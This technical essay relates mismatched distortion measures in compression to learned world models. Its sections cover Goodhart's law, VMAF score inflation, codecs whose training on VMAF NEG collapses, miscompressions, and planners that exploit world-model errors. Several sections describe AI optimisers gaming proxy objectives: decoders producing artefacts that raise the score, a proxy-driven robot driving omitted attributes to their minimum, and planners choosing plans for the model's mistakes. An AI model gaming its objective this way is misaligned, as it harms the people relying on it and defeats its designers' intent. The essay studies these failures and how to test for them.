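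When the measure is wrong, an optimal code and a slightly worse one can behave very differently. Suppose engineers compress a Gaussian source with a limit D on the mean squared error, but the intended penalty is the fourth power of the error. The errors of an optimal code are Gaussian with variance D, so their average fourth power is 3D². For codes that use even slightly more bits than D requires, the worst-case average fourth power is infinite, because such a code can use its spare bits to allow an occasional enormous error while keeping the mean squared error within D.

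Niesen and colleagues give conditions that rule out this jump. Roughly, both measures must be continuous, the worst case must be finite for some rate above the minimum, and the intended penalty must grow strictly more slowly than the training penalty. They apply the result to a proposal to choose a model of human vision by simulating the optimal code for each candidate measure and having people rate the images. Without such conditions, the measure whose images people rate highest might be a poor choice for the imperfect codes that engineers can build.

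Even when there is no jump, the worst case can rise steeply. Niesen and colleagues solve the case of two Gaussian components with equal variances and equal training weights. If the intended weights are 1,000 and 1, the optimal code, which divides its error equally, has an intended penalty of 500.5D under their formula. The worst case is 571D at 0.014 bits above the minimum and 898D at 0.72 bits above it, close to the limit of 1,000D. A safety test on one encoder is therefore weak evidence about a cheaper version with nearly the same training score, because the two may distribute their errors differently.

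### What a better decoder can repair

In these results, both the encoder and the decoder are built for the wrong measure, while much of the other theory assumes that only the encoder is. In *Mismatched Rate-Distortion Theory* (2022), the encoder picks the reconstruction with the smallest penalty under d₀ from a list, but the result is scored under the true measure, d₁. The designers can draw up the list with d₁ in mind.

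In the ten-component example, a matched decoder would never do worse on the hazard than guessing the average, so the hazard's error would be at most 0.01. The worst possible intended penalty would drop from 460 to 10.45, the same as for the encoder from reverse water-filling. Reducing it further to 0.85 would require information about the hazard that the encoder never sent.

For the yes-or-no flag, a matched decoder can only change its blind guess. If a miss has a penalty of 10,000, always answering "hazard" lowers the average penalty from 10 to about 1, but it also makes the car brake in every frame.

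Sometimes a well-designed list removes the loss entirely. Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding*, describe a source that emits pairs of fair bits. Errors in the two bits matter equally, but the encoder weights them unequally. Suppose it gives the first bit 20% of the weight and has one bit of rate per pair. With a list drawn at random, the standard analysis gives errors in about 28% of first bits and 2% of second bits, or 15% on average. A matched encoder would average 11%. If the designers make a separate list for each bit, the encoder chooses the best entry from each, so the weights no longer affect its choices and the average falls to 11%.

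Scarlett and colleagues also consider a case with three equally common symbols, in which the encoder counts all errors but the true measure ignores errors on the third. Bringing the true penalty to zero takes 1.58 bits per symbol when the list includes all three symbols, but only 0.67 when the third is removed.

Finding the best decoder is hard in general because changing the decoder also changes what the encoder sends. Le Treust and Tomala (2025) solved this problem, open since 1997, in *Single-Letter Characterization of the Mismatched Distortion-Rate Function*. They treat it as a game in which the decoder commits to its rule first and the encoder then sends whatever scores best on its own measure. The decoder can, for instance, remove an entry by giving it the same output as another. If the rate is unlimited, some optimal decoding rule makes it best for the encoder to transmit the source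 perfectly. This is impossible when the rate is limited, and the best result may require a high rate part of the time and a low rate the rest.

A learned world model falls between these cases. Its designers can retrain the planner on safety labels and leave the encoder frozen, but this repairs only the decoding side. Separate lists correspond to reserving part of the code for the hazard, so that background detail cannot take up that space.

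### Attributes that the measure leaves out

Giving the hazard zero weight is an extreme kind of mismatch that alignment research has modeled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), describe a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person values all L attributes of the world's state, but the robot's proxy objective covers only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a shared constraint limits how high they can all be at once.

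Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its lowest value. If one had not, the robot could still lower it and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and overall utility is the sum of the values themselves. A balanced system with 5 on each has a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no value can go below zero, optimisation raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, for a utility of 14.1.

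A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any chosen level. The states that satisfy the constraint and have at least that much utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or too bad. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

The analogy with an encoder is close in one respect. If the attributes are the accuracies of different details and the shared resource is the bit budget, a detail with no weight in the distortion measure gets no bits. Under reverse water-filling, even a detail with a small positive weight can get none.

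The analogy fails in other respects:

- A sensible decoder limits the damage. The hazard's error cannot exceed its variance, so in the ten-component example the loss from omitting it is at most 10, even with an intended weight of 1,000.
- Details do not always compete. Correlated details can share bits, and an encoder with bits to spare has no need to take any from the hazard.
- The robot in the model changes the world, while an encoder only fails to report part of it.

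Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition even for the original model. In one example, two valuable features, x and y, are subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Maximising x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises slightly for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee harm when the lower limit on y is this high. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although maximising a proxy can be harmful under those functions too.

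Neth proposes two replacements, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. In that case, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

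These conditions suit encoders better than compactness does, because we can check them with reverse water-filling. In the ten-component example, an intended hazard weight of 5 is so low that even the best encoder gives the hazard no bits, so Minimal Balance fails and a training loss that omits the hazard does no harm. With an intended weight of 20, the best encoder gives the hazard 0.9 bits and has a penalty of 0.57. If engineers retrain that encoder on a loss without the hazard, the penalty rises to 0.65 or more, so Actual Balance holds. This could happen when a team fine-tunes a general-purpose encoder for a narrow task.

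Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins. Neth also distinguishes proxies that omit features from proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly, such as an unweighted sum. Plain squared error is the second kind, because it counts the pixels of the exhaust pipe. The theorems of Niesen and colleagues cover squared error, but those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not.

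Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps all omitted attributes constant, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. For an encoder, this would mean holding constant how accurately it encodes the hazard and optimising the rest. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything, so they may be unable to hold the omitted attributes constant.

### Image codecs judged by recognition systems

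The bounds describe the worst code with a given score, not how ordinary codes behave. Image codecs provide some evidence about ordinary codes, because engineers designed many of them for human viewers and people now use them to compress images for recognition systems.

Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, tested two conventional and two neural codecs. With the best codec at 0.1 bits per pixel, a segmentation network's score, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell from 44.5 to 30.5. Fine-tuning the network on compressed images raised the score to 42, recovering 82% of the loss. In image classification with a conventional codec at the same rate, accuracy fell from 81% to 59.5% and recovered to 73% after fine-tuning.

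Fine-tuning the recogniser is the practical equivalent of matching the decoder. Performance recovered after fine-tuning, which shows that most of the information needed for these tasks had survived compression, even though the codecs were not designed for them. With a neural codec at 0.4 bits per pixel and a fine-tuned network, the object detection score fell by only half a point, while the files were less than a tenth of their original size.

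More recent results are less uniform. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on more than a million images compressed with 11 codecs. It divides the loss in performance into a generalisation gap, which fine-tuning recovers, and an information gap, which remains after fine-tuning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL with a conventional codec (JPEG), a learned one (ELIC) and a generative one (MS-ILLM), which fills in plausible detail. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, and SEEDBench covers a wider range of questions.

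| Test and codec | Original images | Compressed | After fine-tuning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, JPEG | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 81% |
| POPE, ELIC | 86.2 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 60% |
| POPE, MS-ILLM | 86.2 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 51% |
| SEEDBench, JPEG | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 28% |
| SEEDBench, ELIC | 73.8 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 49% |
| SEEDBench, MS-ILLM | 73.8 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning can appear to repair most of a codec's damage on one test and little of it on another. Better fine-tuning might recover more, so the remaining loss is only an upper estimate of the missing information. Larger models were not consistently more robust to compression, although the study included only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

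Generative codecs often did well on general questions about images but badly on reading text. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the generative codec StableCodec lowered the average text-reading score by 662 points, while ELIC lowered it by 87. The two codecs did about equally well on GQA, a test of general questions, so anyone who had run only that kind of test would have missed the problem. Generative codecs target very low bit rates, which may explain part of the difference in reading.

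Local detail seems to suffer most in other studies too. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) reports that classification accuracy stayed fairly stable over a wide range of compression levels, while detection and segmentation were much more sensitive. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) tested remote driving and found that the newer video codec H.265 harmed object detection far more than the older H.264, and that the effect varied by object class. Compressing data from lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, also caused a loss, which adding video reduced by 2.8% to 18.6%.

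The clearest evidence on small objects comes from aerial images. Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, used a dataset in which 36% of the objects cover less than 16 by 16 pixels. At about 0.2 bits per pixel, the standard codec AVIF reduced a detector's average precision on these tiny objects from 8.72 to 4.58. The researchers also tested a method that transmits only the regions where a detector on the camera finds an object with high confidence. At a standard confidence threshold, this method omitted 41.5% of the tiny objects, and fine-tuning the receiver cannot recover regions the camera never sent.

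Qi and colleagues then chose regions by weighing the expected number of correct detections against the bytes required. Their method needed 42% fewer bits than a tuned version of the threshold method to reach the same precision on tiny objects, but 25% more to reach the same precision over objects of all sizes.

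## What happens when the measure is optimised hard

Image codecs harm recognition systems only as a side effect. A flawed measure can do far more damage when an optimiser targets it directly, because training then favours reconstructions that score better than they should.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can break the link between a proxy and its goal. Each has a counterpart for distortion measures.

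Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the proxy. Suppose a team trains 100 encoders and ranks them by a test score, which equals true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. If both follow bell curves, on average half of the top encoder's lead over the mean score comes from error. That encoder is still the best choice on the evidence, so the main harm is that it tends to be worse than its score suggests.

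Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks its goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, a measure fitted to viewers' ratings of ordinary compressed video may be badly inaccurate for patterns that no ordinary codec produces.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores. Heavy compression tends to remove both contrast and detail, so contrast is a useful proxy for quality. Raising the contrast afterwards improves the proxy without restoring the detail.

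Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. A supplier that wins contracts by achieving low pixel error has a reason to reduce that error even if its encoder then loses more hazards.

Random error does more harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value are typically off by $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing option about nine times in ten. A wider search makes this worse because it turns up larger errors.

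### A video score and its resistant version

Netflix developed VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) to predict how viewers would rate a processed video compared with the original. The score normally runs from 0 to 100 and combines several simpler measures using a formula learned from viewers' ratings. Developers found that they could raise the score by sharpening a video or increasing its contrast.

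A Netflix memo, Li's *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (2020), explains why. One component of VMAF estimates how much information about the original reaches the viewer through the processed version, as a fraction of what the original itself would convey. In simplified notation, it is

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²S/(V + N)) / Σ log₂(1 + S/N)

The sums run over small regions of the image. S is the variance of the original in a region, N is noise in human vision, and V is noise that the processing added. The gain g is the factor by which processing scaled the original's variations. Compression usually makes g less than 1, which keeps the fraction below 1. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 gives g = 1.5 and V = 0. In a region where S is ten times N, the fraction is then log₂(23.5)/log₂(11) = 1.32, which would mean that the processed picture conveys more of the original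 than the original itself does.

Li notes that moderate enhancement can improve a video for viewers, but that VMAF overestimates the quality of video that has been enhanced too much. People who compare codecs also want to measure compression separately from enhancement. Netflix therefore released VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which caps g at 1 and puts a similar limit on a second component.

Li tested both versions on an uncompressed frame, with the upper limit of 100 switched off. Equalising the contrast raised VMAF from 97 to 144, while VMAF NEG fell from 97 to 79. Li also compared two modes of the video encoder libaom. The mode tuned for VMAF scored higher than the ordinary mode on VMAF (104.8 versus 95.1) but lower on VMAF NEG (87.7 versus 93.4).

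The two versions agreed with viewers' ratings about equally well on two collections of compressed video. Comparing them with human judgement on ordinary examples therefore did not reveal that one was much easier to exploit.

VMAF NEG was harder to inflate than VMAF, but not impossible. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) applied standard filters to 618 videos and used a genetic algorithm to find the settings that raised VMAF most. The most effective filter, which boosts local contrast, raised VMAF by a median of 50% and a maximum of 218.8%. When the score rose by more than 50%, the picture usually looked worse.

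In one test, 114 people compared versions of six videos. They preferred the original to a filtered version in 58% of direct comparisons, although the filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average. The most effective method for raising VMAF NEG combined a brightness correction with sharpening, and increased the score by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%.

Human preference is also a flawed measure. Viewers preferred one filter's output to the original, and Siniukov and colleagues concluded that people tend to choose the most attractive picture. They recommend combining viewer tests with measures of similarity to the original.

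### Training a codec on the score

A neural codec has millions of trainable parameters, compared with a filter's few settings. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training optimises VMAF NEG directly. They trained three learned image codecs on squared error, then tuned either the encoder or the decoder on VMAF NEG while keeping the other fixed. They kept the average bit rate within 1% of the starting codec's.

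The table shows VMAF NEG for the brightness channel and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error. A drop of 10 decibels (dB) in PSNR means ten times the squared error.

| Codec | Part tuned on VMAF NEG | VMAF NEG | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | None | 79.8 | 31.6 |
| Cheng2020 | Encoder | 82.8 | 29.2 |
| Cheng2020 | Decoder | 85.1 | 13.9 |
| Mbt2018 | None | 78.8 | 31.7 |
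| Mbt2018 | Encoder | 82.5 | 29.9 |
| Mbt2018 | Decoder | 82.0 | 20.9 |
| TCM | None | 87.2 | 35.2 |
| TCM | Encoder | 89.4 | 31.9 |
| TCM | Decoder | 89.9 | 13.6 |

Tuning Cheng2020's decoder raised the score by 5.3 points and made the squared error nearly 60 times as large. Horizontal lines covered the pictures, and ripples appeared around edges. The other two decoders produced checkerboard patterns. Tuning Cheng2020's encoder raised the score by 3 points and the squared error by about 70%. For Mbt2018, the tuned decoder scored slightly lower than the tuned encoder, even though its squared error was eight times as large.

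Fingscheidt and colleagues then tuned one block of the decoder at a time, for a single pass through the training data. In Cheng2020, tuning the fourth block gave a score of 81.7 and a PSNR of 30.6 dB. Tuning the last block gave almost the same score, 81.9, but a PSNR of only 23.5 dB. The last block has about 10,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number in the fourth. The loss in PSNR came mainly from tuning the final layers, which turn the code into pixels.

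Tuning the encoder probably did less harm because an encoder can only choose among the pictures that a fixed decoder can produce, and this decoder had learned to keep squared error low. A decoder in training can add a pattern to every picture. Keeping part of a system fixed therefore limits how far training can exploit the measure, although it does not correct the measure.

### Mixed losses

Fingscheidt and colleagues prevented the collapse by combining three measures in one loss:

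L = R + λ [ α · MSE + β · β′ (1 − MS-SSIM) + γ · γ′ (100 − VMAF NEG) ]

R is the bit rate, λ sets the balance between rate and distortion, and MSE is the mean squared error. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. The constants β′ and γ′ put the three measures on similar scales. The shares α, β and γ add up to 1.

For Cheng2020's decoder, small shares of the other measures were enough:

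| MSE share | MS-SSIM share | VMAF NEG share | VMAF NEG | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 79.6 | 31.6 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 81.1 | 31.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 81.4 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 81.8 | 31.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 85.1 | 13.9 |

With 80% of the weight on VMAF NEG, the score rose by about 2 points and PSNR fell by only half a decibel. Removing the last 20% of the weight from the other two measures caused the collapse.

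A small share of squared error can have such a large effect because it limits how large the squared error can get. If the other two terms are not negative, a 10% share keeps the squared error to at most ten times the total distortion. The worst-case bounds for mismatched measures work the same way, and both limits disappear when the weight reaches zero.

Fingscheidt and colleagues ranked each mix on PSNR, MS-SSIM and VMAF NEG for all three codecs. The best mix for encoders had 20% squared error and 40% of each of the other two measures. The best mix for decoders had 80% squared error and 10% of each of the other two, but its lead depends partly on one score that is out of line with those of neighbouring mixes. The ranking uses the same three measures as the loss, and the researchers inspected sample images but did not run a viewer test, so the ranking would not reveal any weakness that all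 three measures might share.

A checkerboard over the whole picture greatly raises the mean squared error (MSE), so giving MSE even a small weight in the mix prevents it. Leaving out a small hazard such as the exhaust pipe barely changes the MSE, and probably has little effect on the other two measures. Mixing general-purpose measures therefore protects the picture as a whole, but it protects a small hazard only if at least one of the measures penalizes leaving it out.

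### Miscompressions

Lines and checkerboards are easy to see, but some neural codecs make a less obvious kind of reconstruction error, one that changes the meaning of an image or of a detail in it. Hofer and Böhme (2024) coined the term "miscompression" for this in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*. Their test is whether a person would describe the detail differently after compression.

In one example, a car's brake lights are no longer lit after compression. In another, the arrows on a traffic light have become round lights, which would normally allow drivers to go in any direction. HiFiC, a generative codec, changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The new digits were sharp, and Google's text-recognition software also read them as 2254-7664. In a conventional JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, but viewers could see the damage and know not to rely on them.

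*The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (Hofer, 2026) describes how some office scanners changed digits in documents, for example from 6 to 8, a fault David Kriesel discovered in 2013. The scanners' compression method stored one copy of each symbol and reused it for patches that looked similar, and a bug made it match different digits. The manufacturer could fix that bug, but miscompressions come from what a network has learned about typical images, and Hofer reports that there is not yet a reliable way to detect or prevent them.

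Hofer and Böhme suspect that training gives too much weight to perceptual measures, which score how realistic a picture looks. A decoder can then score well by inventing plausible detail. The pictures would actually look good but would no longer be accurate, which would make this a milder version of the VMAF NEG failure.

In *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, Hofer and Böhme (2025) studied how common miscompressions are. They compressed 1,563 photographs with six neural codecs, each at a low-quality and a high-quality setting, for a total of 12 models. Over ten months, three trained labellers compared the results with the originals and marked 18,019 miscompressions.

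The labellers often disagreed. As a check, all three examined the same 50 images. They agreed on 29, marking a miscompression in 12 and none in 17. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43, and it fell to 0.29 when the labellers also had to agree closely on where the error was. Since only one labeller examined most images, the exact counts are uncertain.

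The table shows the share of images with at least one miscompression. The low setting aimed for 0.25 bits per pixel and the high setting for 0.75. LPIPS is a perceptual measure that compares the activity two images produce inside a neural network. The numbers of images viewed show that some codecs compressed only one of the collection's two halves, here called A and B.

| Codec | Training measure | Images | Low quality | High quality |
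|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Squared error | Half A | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| CDC | Squared error and LPIPS | Half A | 49.4% | 20.1% |
| Hyperprior | MS-SSIM | Half B | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| STF | Squared error | Half B | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| HiFiC | Squared error and LPIPS | Both | 69.2% | 23.9% |

The sixth codec, a version of the new JPEG AI standard, produced miscompressions in 64.5% of images at low quality and 16.5% at high quality. These rates probably overstate the problem for photographs in general, because Hofer and Böhme kept only images with people, signs, vehicles, buildings or similar content.

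The two Hyperprior codecs have the same design but were trained on different measures, so they offer the most direct comparison. At high quality, the version trained on MS-SSIM had miscompressions in nearly five times as many images as the version trained on squared error. Hofer attributes the difference to perceptual training. However, the two versions compressed different photographs, and their bit rates only roughly matched. Hofer and Böhme warn that differences in bit rate explain much of the variation between codecs in how much area is affected.

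STF was also trained on squared error, yet it had more miscompressions than the MS-SSIM codec on the same half of the photographs. Training on squared error therefore doesn't guarantee that a codec will preserve meaning. Miscompressions typically cover about 0.1% of an image, so, like the exhaust pipe, they add little to the average error.

### Whether people notice

In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) showed 115 computer science students original images side by side with the versions that someone else had supposedly received online. Each student saw 12 pairs, six of which contained a miscompression. The students said whether they saw any difference and, if so, rated on a six-point scale how likely it was to cause a misunderstanding.

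Most students noticed a difference, even with the least noticeable miscompression, in which open window shades appeared closed (64%). On average, they rated the risk of misunderstanding about one point higher for miscompressions than for other neurally compressed images. With miscompressions, they were also more likely to think that someone had edited the image on purpose, and less likely to blame distortion.

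The study did not record which differences the students saw. In one pair, a red windsock had lost its colour. Almost all the students reported a difference, but they rated a misunderstanding as unlikely. Hofer and Böhme think the students may have noticed a general blur rather than the missing colour.

The students also had the original for comparison. Someone who sees only the reconstruction is much less likely to notice the error, and a planner that works from a latent state never has access to the original.

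### Pressure from the planner

These codec results apply to world models only by analogy, because developers seldom train world models on scores like VMAF, and a planner normally works from the code instead of a decoded picture. The evidence that training can exploit a distortion measure is strong for image codecs, where the same failure appeared in three designs. The closest parallel in world models is that latent-prediction models can collapse to a single code unless developers take precautions to prevent it.

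Optimisation also happens after training, when a planner uses the world model to search for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the latent state omits a hazard, a plan that runs into the hazard can have a predicted cost as low as a safe plan's, or lower.

Suppose one candidate plan in ten drives over debris that the latent state omits. The latent state does include traffic, and the lane with the debris is slightly faster because other drivers avoid it. The planner then picks a plan with debris whenever it considers one. The probability that it picks such a plan is 10% with one candidate, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. If debris were unrelated to speed, the probability would stay at 10% however many plans the planner compared. If lanes with debris were slower, comparing more plans would make the car safer.

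If the encoder omits a hazard but the latent state retains an advantage that comes with it, a harder search makes the omission more dangerous. This may be common, because people tend to leave space around hazards and caution usually takes time.

Experiments have shown that planners exploit errors in world models. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method, a standard planner. In each round it generates 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and generates the next 300 around those. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door into another room. With more rounds, the predicted cost kept falling, but the plan's success rate also fell, from 56% of problems after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

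They traced how this happened by executing 50 candidate plans from the same round. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly for the model's mistakes.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling good plans from bad ones. On the door task, it did so correctly 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

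An earlier study, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that the cross-entropy method was fairly safe. It compared the method with a planner that follows the model's gradient to improve its actions. On a maze task, the gradient planner reached a low predicted cost but made no real progress towards the goal, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between prediction and result. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems for the cross-entropy method on a maze task with the same family of world models. The method's robustness seems to depend on the task.

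Neither study shows a planner exploiting a detail that the encoder left out. In the door task, the planner exploited a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one unit in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, which led the planner to choose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

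The remedies also target prediction errors. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the total action that would lead from one to the other. They penalized plans whose actions did not match the estimate, which raised the success rate from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. A plan to drive over an exhaust pipe that the encoder omitted would pass this check, because the car's predicted movement would match its actions.

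Agrawal and colleagues retrained the world model on actions and codes that had been changed slightly to make its predictions as wrong as possible. The gradient planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. But they kept the encoder fixed, so the retraining could not restore details the encoder had dropped. They also measured the gap between prediction and reality by passing the simulator's final frame through the same encoder. If a plan ended in a hazard the encoder omits, that gap would be zero as long as the model predicted everything else correctly.

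The claim that planners exploit details an encoder omits therefore rests on an argument and on related failures, such as the Doom controller that did well in a simulation where monsters failed to shoot. A direct test would compare an encoder that omits a hazard with one that keeps it, and count collisions as the planner searches more widely.

Limiting the search is another possible defence, but designers would need to know where to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that designers cannot know this in advance. A trained system never fits its objective exactly, and the objective never fully captures its designers' intent. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can calculate when further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

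Testing can sometimes locate the turning point for a narrow task. Tian and colleagues chose a stopping round using about 50 separate problems, and on the door task that round matched the best round on the test problems, with 56% success. This worked because the simulator showed which plans had failed. If the problems used to choose a stopping round contain no debris, they cannot show when a longer search starts to steer the car over it.

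## Measuring whether an encoder kept the hazard

Designers have to test directly whether an encoder kept a particular hazard, either in the latent state or in the machine's behaviour, because neither a low training loss nor good average performance shows that it did. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy ran both kinds of test in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), using a robot arm and two tasks modelled on cooking.

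### Overheated wax and spilled rice

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax at or below 72°C. The arm carried a colour camera and an infrared camera, which registers heat. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm, and trained two Dreamer world models on the recordings. One model received only the colour images, and the other received both the colour and infrared images.

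Each world model then served as the basis for a safety filter, a program that lets the robot's ordinary controller act until it predicts a failure and then takes over. The filter rates an action a in latent state z as

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here ℓ(z) is the output of a classifier, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. Q is therefore the lowest value of ℓ that the robot would reach if it took action a and then acted as safely as it could. When Q for the controller's action falls to a set threshold, the filter replaces that action with the one that has the highest Q.

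The ordinary controller held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it to prevent a failure. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to do so in 17 of 20. The colour-only filter often took over before the wax was too hot, but then usually left the pan on the hotplate. This may be because its world model did not predict that lifting the pan would prevent overheating. Given a recording in which the arm lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe, the model still predicted overheating.

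In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone and cools down outside it, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated without any visible sign. The filter that also had infrared images drove the vehicle out in time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with visible damage as the proxy, because the colour-only filter in effect learned to avoid visible damage without preventing the overheating.

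In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. Here the extra sensor was a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Kim and colleagues trained the models on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. They then let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times with no filter and recorded each model's predicted probability of a spill. The colour-only model put the probability below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so only once.

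Kim and colleagues call the wax failure an estimation gap, because colour images do not reliably show whether the wax is currently too hot. The rice failure is a prediction gap, because the camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle contains anything to spill.

### A score for the information kept

To measure how much an encoder's output reveals about safety, Kim and colleagues took recordings that the encoder had not trained on and labelled each frame safe or unsafe. They used 80% of the recordings to train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoder's output and turns it into a probability that the frame is unsafe. Another 10% served to correct probabilities that were too confident or too cautious, and the last 10% to test the probe. The score is

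(H(Y) − C) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the safety label Y, the uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the frame. C is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so C is the uncertainty that remains. A probe scores 0 if it always gives the overall share of unsafe frames as its probability that a frame is unsafe, and 1 if it always gives the correct label a probability of 1. The numerator, H(Y) − C, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the encoder's output and the label, because a better probe might extract more.

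The table gives the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe frames and the accuracy on unsafe frames.

| Task and sensor | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
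| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The colour encoder in the wax task is ten percentage points less accurate than the infrared one, but it provides little more than a quarter as much information, as measured by the information score. The wax figures are rough because Kim and colleagues had 40 recordings for this test, so a gap of ten percentage points amounts to four recordings.

In the rice task, the colour encoder scored 0.962 even though the model built on it failed to foresee spills. The label described the current frame, where a spill in progress is easy to see. A planner needs to know whether a spill is coming, so a label such as "rice will spill within the next second" would have tested the encoder better.

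### Why accuracy flatters an encoder

Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames and 20 of them contain a hazard, so the entropy of the hazard label is 0.141 bits. One encoder drops the hazard entirely. A second passes on a vague sign that appears in 150 frames, including 18 of the 20 with a hazard. A third passes on a clearer sign that appears in 40 frames, including all 20. Each encoder's probe predicts "hazard" when the probability of a hazard is at least 50%.

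| Sign of the hazard | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 50% | 0 |
| Vague | 98% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Clear | 98% | 99% | 0.72 |

Accuracy is the same for all three encoders. Balanced accuracy is higher for the encoder with the clear sign, but it stays at chance level for the one with the vague sign, because a frame with that sign has only a 12% chance of containing a hazard and the probe still classifies it as safe. A car could still slow down in the 150 frames with the vague sign and be prepared for 18 of the 20 hazards. The information score reflects this benefit because it depends on the probabilities themselves.

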